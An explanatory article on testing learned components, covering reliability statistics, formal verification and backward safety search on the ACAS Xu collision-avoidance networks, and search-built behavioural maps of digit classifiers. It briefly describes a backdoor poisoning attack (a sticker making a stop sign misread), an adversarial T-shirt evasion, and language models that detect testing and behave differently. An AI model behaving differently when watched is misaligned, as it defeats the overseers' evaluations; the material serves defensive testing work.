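# Testing machine-learning components: adversarial testing, behavioural maps and post-hoc validation of training data

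## Why learned components are hard to test, and the techniques proposed

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To build a pedestrian detector for a car, for example, engineers collect photographs and a training algorithm fits the detector to them. Learned components now control robots, interpret camera images for vehicles and help doctors read medical scans. Mistakes by some of these components could kill someone, so the people responsible need good grounds for trusting them before they go into service. Methods developed for hand-written software provide fewer such grounds than one might hope, so researchers have proposed other techniques: searching for failures on purpose, charting behaviour across situations, proving properties mathematically, examining the training data after training, and watching the component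 while it runs.

### How a component learns from data

The most widely used method, supervised learning, uses examples that each pair an input, such as an image, with a label giving the right answer, such as "pedestrian". The component, typically a neural network, has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The training algorithm repeatedly runs the examples through the network, compares the outputs with the labels and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for controllers, uses no labels. The controller tries actions, often in a simulator, and the algorithm shifts it towards actions that earn more reward.

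Developers usually divide their data into training, validation and test data. They use the training data to set the parameters of several versions of a model, which differ in size or settings, and keep the version that does best on the validation data. Picking the best of fifty versions this way partly fits the choice to the validation data, so that version's score will overstate how well it performs on new data. Developers therefore don't use the test data until they have chosen a version. Measuring performance on the test data is called held-out testing.

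How developers split the data into training and test sets also matters. If they split dated records at random, the component trains on some records that are later than those it is tested on, an advantage it will never have in service. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tell assessors to review the split for biases of time and place.

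Safety engineers use "validation" to mean checking that a finished system suits its purpose, and "verification" to mean checking that it meets its specification. In "post-hoc validation of training data", validation instead means examining the data after a component has been trained on it, to find errors, gaps, misleading patterns or tampering.

### What "high-consequence" means in practice

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment, such as flight controls, ventilators, reactor shutdown systems and train brakes. No such system is free of risk, so engineers consider how often a harm would occur together with how severe it would be, and try to bring the combined risk below a level that society tolerates. Industry standards grade safety requirements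 from safety integrity level 1 to level 4. The report gives traffic lights as a possible example of level 1 and electronic flight controls as a possible example of level 4.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites some very strict reliability requirements, including fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil transport aircraft, or one per billion flight hours, and 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor on urban trains. The aircraft requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of a thousand aircraft with thirty-year lives would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

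The National Academies committee compared the best score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at the end of 2024 with a required error rate of 10⁻⁹. The score was 97.0 per cent. The comparison is loose, since a wrong label on one photograph need not cause a crash, and a car's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian. The label on a single image is an open-loop property, which concerns one output, while whether the car hits anybody over a whole journey is a closed-loop property, which depends on the brakes, the other sensors and everything else in the system. Still, the two error rates differ by a factor of thirty million, and the committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone could not bridge the gap, so the rest of the system has to make up the difference.

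### Where ordinary software testing carries over badly

A tester of hand-written software normally works from a specification, which states what the program should do. The tester derives test cases from it, each with an expected result. An oracle is whatever the tester uses to determine the correct output for a given input.

Nobody can write a specification for a pedestrian detector. The National Academies committee observed that it is unclear how one would specify that an image contains a car. The training examples have to serve as the specification, and they can never cover every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that responses vary smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms do not guarantee this.

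The oracle is often a person who draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. People miss some objects and mislabel others, so when the component and the oracle disagree, the oracle may be wrong. Labelling by hand is also slow, which matters when there are millions of tests. A few tasks don't need a person to supply the right answer. For example, if a component predicts where a nearby car will be in three seconds, the prediction can be compared with the car's actual position three seconds later.

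Code coverage is also much less informative for neural networks. Testers of ordinary programs track which lines and branches their tests have run, and a line that has never run is an obvious gap. A typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on nearly every input, with different numbers, so a tester can reach practically full coverage with one photograph and learn almost nothing from it.

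Faults in learned components are also hard to locate. A programmer can usually trace a failure in a hand-written program to some line and change it, but a learned component may fail because of its data even if its code is correct. The data may have gaps or wrong labels, or contain a coincidence that the component learns to use as a shortcut. Developers found that one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Held-out testing is poorly suited to catching such a shortcut, because if the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, they also show bears in snow. Training also tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones, because that lowers the average error.

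Hand-written software is also hard to test. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that digital systems in general respond discontinuously, so engineers cannot overload a program and infer a safety margin from its survival, as they might with a beam. They also quoted the aviation guidance of the time, which acknowledged that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. The guidance called for good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. But developers of ordinary software can at least read the code and trace each requirement to the lines that meet it, while a learned component gives them much less to read.

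### How much a clean test record can show

One response is to test the component for a very long time without examining its internals. The arithmetic for such testing is the same for learned and hand-written components.

Suppose a component fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it survives n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and statisticians conventionally draw the line at a chance of 5 per cent:

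(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The bound is about 1 per cent after 300 clean trials and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000. The true rate may be far lower, but any rate above the bound would have produced at least one failure at least 95 per cent of the time.

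If each flight hour counts as a trial, testers need three billion hours without a failure to bring the bound down to the aircraft requirement of one failure per billion hours. This would take one aircraft flying day and night about 342,000 years, or a thousand aircraft 342 years. A single failure raises the total needed to roughly 4.7 billion hours, even if the engineers leave the component unchanged. If they change it, the count in principle starts again, because they are now testing a different component.

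Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), met the same problem when they asked how long testers would have to wait for a first failure. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies.

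Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which begins with an observer's prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who begins in ignorance, the probability that a system will survive a further time t after running for t₀ without failure is t₀/(t + t₀). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another thousand, and an observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours must first watch a billion without failure. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on the prior. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million before testing.

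Laboratory testing can support modest reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini reported that British guidelines for the nuclear industry never allowed designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure support that figure, and a laboratory can run that many tests. However, the plant then needs separate safety mechanisms to provide the rest of the protection.

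Finding and fixing faults helps engineers get around the limit, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often are removed first. After the 40th failure in tests of one command-and-control system, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times. Simulation on fast computers helps more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that it had made very extensive testing feasible. The doubt is then about other things, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy.

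Redundancy looks like the most promising way around this problem, but its benefit depends largely on the components failing independently. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million inputs, and fail independently, then two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. Two detectors that learned from similar photographs will probably both perform badly in the dark. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar beside a camera, gives a better reason to expect independent failures, but somebody would still have to measure the very small rate of joint failures.

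This arithmetic also assumes that the trials follow the operational distribution, which is how often each situation comes up in real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. The warning matters more for learned components, because their errors cluster in situations that were rare in training. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee gives the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on data from a university hospital's patients and is then used in a hospital that treats military veterans or people from rural areas.

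Even without any shift, a low overall failure rate can hide a higher rate under particular conditions. Suppose fog accounts for one trial in a hundred. Three thousand trials without a failure bound the overall failure rate at 0.1 per cent, but only about thirty of them took place in fog, so the bound for fog alone is around 10 per cent. Language models can also break the assumption because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

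### The techniques and the claims they support

The table compares the alternatives to plain testing by the kind of claim each can support. Operating conditions are the situations in which a component is meant to work, which engineers call the operational design domain. A valid test input is a generated input that a human expert would recognise as belonging to the task.

| Technique | Question | Claim it can support | What the claim depends on |
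|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out testing | How often does the component err on data from the same source as its training data? | "The rate is below x," at a stated confidence | Test data that follow the operational distribution; correct labels |
| Adversarial testing: deliberate search by people or algorithms | Is there an input or situation in which it fails? | "A failure exists," with an example | Valid test inputs; if the search finds nothing, how hard it looked |
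| Behavioural map | Where does it fail, and how does its behaviour change from region to region? | "Failures lie in this region"; "we found none in that one" | Axes that capture what matters; enough samples in each region |
| Formal verification: mathematical proof | Can any input in a stated range violate a stated property? | "No failure in this region" | A property that mathematics can express; a faithful model of the world |
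| Post-hoc validation of training data | What did the component learn from, and what was wrong with it? | "The data have this flaw" | Access to the data; further tests to show the effect on behaviour |
| Runtime monitoring | Can the component handle the situation it is in now? | "This input lies outside the operating conditions" | A monitor that rarely errs; a safe fallback |

A failing input found by adversarial search shows that failures exist but not how often they occur in ordinary use, because the tester searched for failures instead of sampling typical inputs. This limitation matters more for accidental failures than for deliberate attacks, because an attacker also searches for failing inputs. Smith and colleagues illustrate such evasion attacks with a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides its wearer from a person detector. Tests on ordinary clothing would not have revealed this weakness,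 and a low failure rate in those tests offers no protection against someone wearing the shirt.

"Behavioural map" has no single accepted definition. Here it means a chart that divides the possible inputs or situations into regions and shows how the component behaves in each. The National Academies committee recommends a similar approach called scenario-driven development. Designers first break the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto an expressway. A separate team then measures the component's error rate in each one. This is considerably more useful than a single average, because designers can demand far fewer errors where the harm would be worst. But the catalogue has to include the features that matter. A map of an animal classifier by lighting and distance would not show its dependence on snow. Each region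 also needs its own tests, as the fog example showed, and the number of regions grows quickly as axes are added.

A proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every input in the stated range. But it applies to a formal description of the component and its surroundings, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that no proof can show that this description matches the real world.

Examining the training data can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. In a data-poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training examples. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier learned to misread a stop sign as another sign whenever a certain sticker was on it. Held-out tests on signs without stickers would not reveal the problem, but someone inspecting the training images might notice the odd ones. However, finding the examples responsible for a particular output is slow. The National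 Academies committee compares the available tools to programmers' debuggers and calls for versions that need less labour.

### Sandia's proposals for a full assessment

In practice an assessor would combine several of these techniques, and the Sandia paper sets out one way to do it. Smith and colleagues adapt red teaming, in which a group plays the attacker against its own side's system. They want the team to be independent of the developers, partly so that its members can report bad news without fearing for their careers. The team examines the computing infrastructure around the component, the component's performance, and its weakness to adversarial attack. The infrastructure is easy to overlook, but an intruder who can replace the saved model file, or change the threshold at which the system acts, does not need an adversarial input.

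To assess performance, the team inspects the training and evaluation data, compares them with data sampled from the place of deployment, and reviews the source code. Ideally, it then retrains the model independently and evaluates the result in conditions like those of the deployed system. It reports results separately for important subgroups, which is a step towards a behavioural map. The only runtime monitoring is watching for data drift after deployment, and formal verification is not included.

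In a table of what assessors need, Smith and colleagues rate the training and evaluation data as "critical" for assessing both performance and adversarial weakness, meaning that neither assessment can be completed satisfactorily without that data. They rate documentation only "medium". In their scheme for grading risk, failure to provide the data counts towards a high-risk rating. An outside assessor who receives only a finished product and its manual is therefore in a weak position. Smith and colleagues would like assessment to begin before the component goes into a final system.

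Their paper proposes such an assessment but reports no trial on a real system, so it doesn't show whether the assessment would catch a failure that the developers had missed. The US Defense Department has since published *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, which adds emergent behaviour and how people and machines work together to the list of things to test.

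*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), from Sandia, Los Alamos National Laboratory and Virginia Tech, addresses how to tell users what testers know about a system. It scores a system from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, including performance, robustness and security. A system that performs badly can still score high on performance, because the score measures how well people know its performance. Level 3 requires testers to have evaluated performance systematically on the user's intended task, with at least one estimate of uncertainty. The level a user should require depends on the stakes. In the paper's example, an analyst working on nuclear non-proliferation needs a higher level than a curious student does.

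## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: mapping and proving a small component

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it advises the aircraft either to carry on or to turn away from a nearby aircraft. For an early prototype, researchers trained small neural networks to choose the advice, and those networks are now one of the most popular test cases for formal verification. They take only a few numbers as input, so researchers can chart their behaviour in detail, prove some of their properties and, with some rounding, check every case. Yet networks that had passed several proofs steered simulated aircraft into near-collisions.

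### From a rule table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu's designers had a computer work out its rules instead of writing them by hand. They set up the encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem, in which the aim is to avoid collisions with as few needless alerts as possible, and the computer calculated a score for each action in millions of situations. Seven numbers describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Of the five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" means that the drone need not turn, and the others are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong ones at 3 degrees per second.

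The full table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed entries where the scores changed smoothly, but the table still held 600 million numbers and needed more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wanted a version under 120 megabytes, small enough to fit on older computers. They trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores, which cut the storage about a thousandfold, to 2.4 megabytes.

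The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five numbers as inputs and produces five scores, and only one network needs to run at a time.

Unusually for a learned component, this one had an oracle, because the table gives the intended advisory at each of its 120 million points. The single large network chose a different advisory from the table at 2.02 per cent of them. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, however, the network had 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.55 for the table. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smoother behaviour between the table's points, where the table uses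 the nearest entry, so some departures from the table were apparently improvements.

### Plots of the advice

Julian and colleagues also plotted the networks' advice. The drone sits at the centre of each plot, and the colour at any other point shows which advisory it would receive if the intruder were there. The intruder's heading, the speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory are fixed within each plot. These are behavioural maps of the kind described earlier, and they make the policy easy to inspect. For example, the region of strong turns shrinks when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for longer, and right turns take up more of the plot when the previous advisory was a weak right.

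Plots of the scores also helped to explain a fault. The first set of 45 small networks led to 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters, compared with 1.47 for an updated version of the table. Julian and colleagues found abrupt jumps in the table's scores, which appeared on a plot as a dark band. The designers had subtracted a penalty from the clear-of-conflict score there to stop alerts from ending too early. The networks reproduced the band's sharp edges badly, and trying to fit them made the networks less accurate elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had the system apply it afterwards by formula, which reduced the rate to 1.56. A second change to the training reduced it to 1.45, slightly better than the table.

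But each plot covers only a small part of the possible situations. Even with only 41 intruder headings and four speeds for each aircraft, covering all 45 networks would take 29,520 plots. The colours also come from a finite number of sampled points, so the plots could miss a wrong advisory that lies between two of them.

### Proving a property of a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to rule such gaps out by proof. They wrote down ten properties that some or all of the networks ought to have. The third covers every input that meets these conditions:

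- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away;
- its bearing is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, so it is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead;
- its heading relative to the drone's is at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost directly towards the drone;
- the drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second;
- the intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second.

For all such inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. In these networks the lowest score determines the advisory, so the property means the drone will always receive an instruction to turn.

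To prove this, Katz and colleagues used a solver to search for a counterexample, meaning an input in the range for which clear of conflict has the lowest score. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for the whole range.

Each network contains 300 units that make this question hard. A unit adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer and applies a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

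ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A unit is therefore either on and passes its sum along unchanged, or off and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm can determine whether they have a solution. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, avoids trying most of these patterns. It extends the simplex algorithm by letting units break the ReLU rule temporarily and then repairing them one by one. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only after the unit has needed five repairs. It also tracks the lowest and highest values that each sum can take. If a unit's sum lies between 2 and 5 for every input in the range, for example, the unit must be on, and the algorithm can skip the off case. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about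 a tenth of the units into cases settled all the others.

They proved the third property for all 42 networks they tested, in just under eight hours of computing. They left out the three networks for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation would last at least another 60 seconds. They proved another property, about distant and much slower intruders, for 41 networks in about four and a half days, but the solver ran out of time on the other four. The general problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case time is likely to grow exponentially with network size.

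Some properties were false, and the researchers had to decide whether each violation mattered. One property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. They took another violation more seriously. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", one network could recommend something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict", which disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

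All ten properties are open-loop, since each concerns a single output of a network. Proving such a property may establish little about safety, as the third shows. Two aircraft flying head-on at those speeds close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet apart they are less than a second from meeting. If they are at the same altitude, a turn at 3 degrees per second will not prevent a collision. The proof establishes that the network gives a sensible instruction at that moment, but the drone needed an instruction much earlier to turn away in time.

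### When rounding errors undermine a proof

Proofs about neural networks usually treat the arithmetic as exact. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Different hardware and software round differently, so the network on the aircraft is not quite the function in the proof. Katz and colleagues also used floating-point arithmetic in their solver, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so rounding errors could affect the proof itself. They measured the accumulated error at intervals and reset the calculation if the error grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

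Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can make a proof false. They worked with image classifiers and a verifier called MIPVerify, which is meant to prove that no small change to a given picture will change its label. They darkened each picture until it only just passed the verifier. Then they adjusted the pixels at random by tiny amounts, mostly around one part in ten million, while staying within the range that the verifier had cleared. They tried 64 pictures with each of five common ways of running the network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an adjusted picture that received a different label.

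Jia and Rinard searched for borderline cases, so 82 in 320 is not the rate at which such proofs fail in ordinary use. For a collision-avoidance network, an error this small would normally matter only where two advisories had almost the same score. Jia and Rinard warned against simply adding a small safety margin to the proof, because the error can be much larger in some networks and an attacker who controls the weights can enlarge it.

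Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported a change to the rules for checking counterexamples. Earlier competitions had allowed a counterexample to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another won points for a counterexample to it. Under the new rules, the input must meet the conditions exactly, and a near miss on the output can no longer overturn another tool's proof. The organisers run each counterexample on one fixed version of the software, and they concede that borderline cases might come out differently on another version.

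### Rounding the inputs to check every case

A simpler approach avoids most of these difficulties for networks with very few inputs. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), Jia and Rinard added a step that rounds each input to the nearest value on a fixed grid before the network runs. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so it behaves like a lookup table, and a tester can run it on all of them.

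They used 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft:

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

Running a network on every one of these inputs took less than a second and produced a complete behavioural map, which is enough to check any property of the rounded network's individual outputs. For one of the properties from Katz and colleagues, only 60 grid points were relevant, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. A conventional verifier took 171 seconds on the larger of their two networks. Testers can also run the check on the software and hardware that the aircraft will use, in which case floating-point error no longer matters.

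The guarantee covers only the rounded network, so the aircraft has to round its inputs too. Jia and Rinard expected little loss from this, since the original table already used the nearest entry. They trained their own networks because the original developers could not release the training data for regulatory reasons.

The method also depends on the network having few inputs. Ten values for each of five inputs give 100,000 combinations, which are easy to test. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and ten shades per pixel would give 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

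### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extended the rounding idea to the closed-loop question of whether the aircraft stay apart. An encounter may last a minute or more, with a new advisory every second, and the number of possible encounters is enormous. Bak and Tran avoided following them all forwards by starting from the collisions:

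1. Take every possible near-collision, meaning that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. Divide these states into small cells by relative position, heading, speeds, previous advisory, and whether the aircraft stay at the same altitude throughout.
2. For each cell, run the equations of motion back one second to find where the aircraft must have been.
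3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which a network really would have given the advisory that led into the cell.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that cell. If the trail leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, then an encounter with a safe beginning can end in a near-collision.
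5. Replay that encounter forwards with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft still come too close, the failure is real. If they do not, make the grid finer and search again.

Bak and Tran proved that if the search clears every cell, the rounded system is safe. They also proved that using finer and finer grids eventually produces either that proof or a real failure of the original system.

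They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, that the drone's sensors are perfect, and that the drone follows each advisory immediately and exactly. Real conditions would be much worse, so a system that fails under these assumptions cannot be considered safe.

The first attempt covered the full range of speeds, with a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This needed four cells for position, 11 for the drone's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading, together with five previous advisories and two vertical cases:

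4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

Bak and Tran did not need to search all of these. The method usually found a path to a near-collision in less than a minute, and when they replayed such paths with the original networks, the aircraft still came too close.

In one encounter, a drone flying at 140 feet per second met an intruder flying at 1,113 feet per second. The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggested that a longer range might help, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

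In another, more worrying encounter, the intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the drone, flying at 114, had already cleared its path. Based on the positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away if both aircraft had flown straight. Instead, the network turned the drone right and kept it turning for the rest of the encounter, back into the intruder's path. The aircraft ended up 254 feet apart.

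Engineers often judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of near-collisions in simulation with and without it. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

In a third failure, the intruder crossed directly behind the drone, where its bearing can be either −180 or +180 degrees. Its actual direction hardly changed, but the number fed to the network jumped from one end of its range to the other. The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the near-collision. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the failure, and a developer could test that by encoding the angle differently.

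They then looked for conditions in which they could prove safety. Many failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so they limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. This time the search proved all of the cells safe, about 3.7 million, in 32 minutes on a large server. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another real failure, with the drone flying at 964 feet per second.

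The proof covers only a narrow range. 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises. The result also applies only to the rounded system. Bak and Tran checked for near-collisions only once a second, and at a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, an intruder can cross the danger zone between two checks. They say existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, but they did not do this.

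### What random simulation would have found

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation would have done. They drew starting positions, headings and speeds uniformly from the whole operating range and ran simulations in batches of 1.5 million, the number Julian and colleagues had used in their first evaluation. They ran a hundred batches for aircraft at the same altitude and a hundred for aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking.

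At the same altitude, each batch contained an average of 17.07 unsafe encounters, or about one in 88,000, so any batch would almost certainly have revealed the problem. With changing vertical separation, the average was only 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. If failures are rare and independent, their number in a batch follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is

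e⁻⁰·⁰⁷ ≈ 0.93

So about 93 per cent of these batches would come out clean, even though the system is unsafe. The 3/n rule still holds, because a clean batch puts the failure rate below about two in a million and the true rate is well below that. But a clean batch does not show that there are no failures. A tester would need about 64 million simulations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one.

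Simulation was also misleading about where the failures lie. Nearly all the failures it found at the same altitude involved a slow drone and a very fast intruder. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but its figures are clear.) The fastest drone in these failures was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 882. When vertical separation was changing, the fastest was 343 in simulation and 964 in the backward search. A developer who relied on the simulations might have concluded the system was safe for any drone flying faster than 500 feet per second.

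None of these rates measures how often a real drone would have a near-collision, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the operating range. Julian and colleagues drew their encounters from a model of real traffic, with sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders. These encounters are closer to what a drone would meet in operation, but the failures are harder to interpret because a near-collision may be due to the noise or to the network's advice. The encounters that Bak and Tran found had no noise, so noise could not have caused the near-collisions.

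### The standard system, and larger networks

The networks in these experiments were a research prototype. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) said that the ACAS Xu controller developed by the standards group RTCA SC-147 takes its advice from lookup tables, and presented the neural networks as an alternative design. The failures that Bak and Tran found are therefore not evidence of a fault in the standard system, but they show that computer analysis can expose serious faults in a proposed component before anyone flies it.

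Proofs about these small networks have become much faster. Reluplex timed out on the property that a network should never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large. By 2021, according to Jia and Rinard, a newer verifier could analyse that property in 1.7 hours and each of the first four properties within ten minutes.

How far the methods extend to large networks is less clear, but the annual competition gives some idea. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 25 sets of test problems, and in 2026 the organisers ranked 13 tools. The ACAS Xu networks were still among the problems in 2026, alongside much larger image classifiers. The winning tool in both years, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds on the network's outputs layer by layer. When the bounds are too loose,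 it splits the problem into cases. It can handle transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

With image classifiers, though, the property is often only that small changes to one particular picture will not change its label. Such a proof covers a tiny part of the possible inputs and does not show that the label was right. Another tool, NNV, has a method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. In both years, the organisers described neural network verification as an open problem.

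Closed-loop analysis has spread mainly to other systems with few inputs. Before Bak and Tran, researchers had used 227 hours of processor time to prove a simpler relative of ACAS Xu safe at one fixed speed for each aircraft. Bak and Tran's method proved the same for the larger ACAS Xu networks, after rounding, in about a minute. Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, take a different approach for spacecraft. They put the network into the equations of motion and approximate the resulting trajectories with polynomials. Where an approximation becomes too inaccurate, they divide the starting conditions into smaller regions, then calculate bounds on the outcome for each region. They apply the method to the motion of one spacecraft relative to another and to a journey from Earth to Mars, and in both cases a few numbers describe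 the state of the system.

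## Digit readers and simulated cars: behavioural maps built by search

Researchers checked every possible input to the collision-avoidance networks. Doing the same for images is infeasible, even for the 28-by-28-pixel pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits.

In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) built a behavioural map of a digit classifier from a few features that a person can recognise, such as the boldness of the strokes and the slant of the digit. Their program, also called DeepHyperion, divides these features into a grid and generates new images to fill it. In each cell it keeps the image that comes closest to fooling the classifier, or that fools it most badly.

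### Choosing the axes

To find suitable features for digits, three of the researchers rated 30 images on a five-point scale for whatever properties seemed important to them. They settled on boldness, smoothness, slant and discontinuity (breaks in the stroke), and then rated 600 more images.

The program also needs a formula for each feature. For boldness, the researchers counted the light pixels (MNIST digits are white on black), and the count had a correlation of 0.67 with their own ratings. Their formula for discontinuity reached 0.90. They dropped smoothness because the best formula reached only 0.05 and the raters had often disagreed with each other. They kept slant, although its formula reached only 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings. Two digits in the same column of a map may therefore not look equally tilted.

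The other test subject was a simulated car that has to stay in its lane. Here the researchers used features of the road, including the radius of its sharpest bend and the number of turns. They also used two features of the driving, namely how much the steering angle varied and the car's average position in the lane. A tester can measure those two only after running the simulation.

### How the search fills the grid

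DeepHyperion uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) described as a way to explore designs. An engineer could use it to find the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. Each combination is a cell in a map, and DeepHyperion looks for the worst behaviour in each cell instead of the best.

For this it needs a score that shows how close an input comes to causing a failure. For a digit, the score is

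confidence in the correct digit − highest confidence in any other digit

If an image shows a 5 and the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.70 to 5 and 0.10 to its next choice, the score is 0.60. If it assigns only 0.40 to 5 and 0.50 to 6, the score is −0.10, and a negative score means the classifier has misread the digit. For the car, the score is the smallest distance between the car's centre and the edge of its lane during the drive, and it becomes negative when the centre leaves the lane.

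The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty grid and a pool of valid inputs. Zohdinasab and colleagues used 900 images of the digit 5 from the MNIST test data, or 40 random roads.
2. Select a varied subset of the pool, run the component on each input, and place the input in the cell that matches its features. If two inputs belong in the same cell, keep the one with the lower score.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly altered copy of the input in it.
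4. Check that the copy is still allowed. A digit must stay inside its frame, for example, and a road must not cross itself. If the copy fails the check, alter it again.
5. Run the component on the copy and measure its features and score.
6. Put the copy in the cell where it now belongs if that cell is empty or the copy has a lower score than the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.
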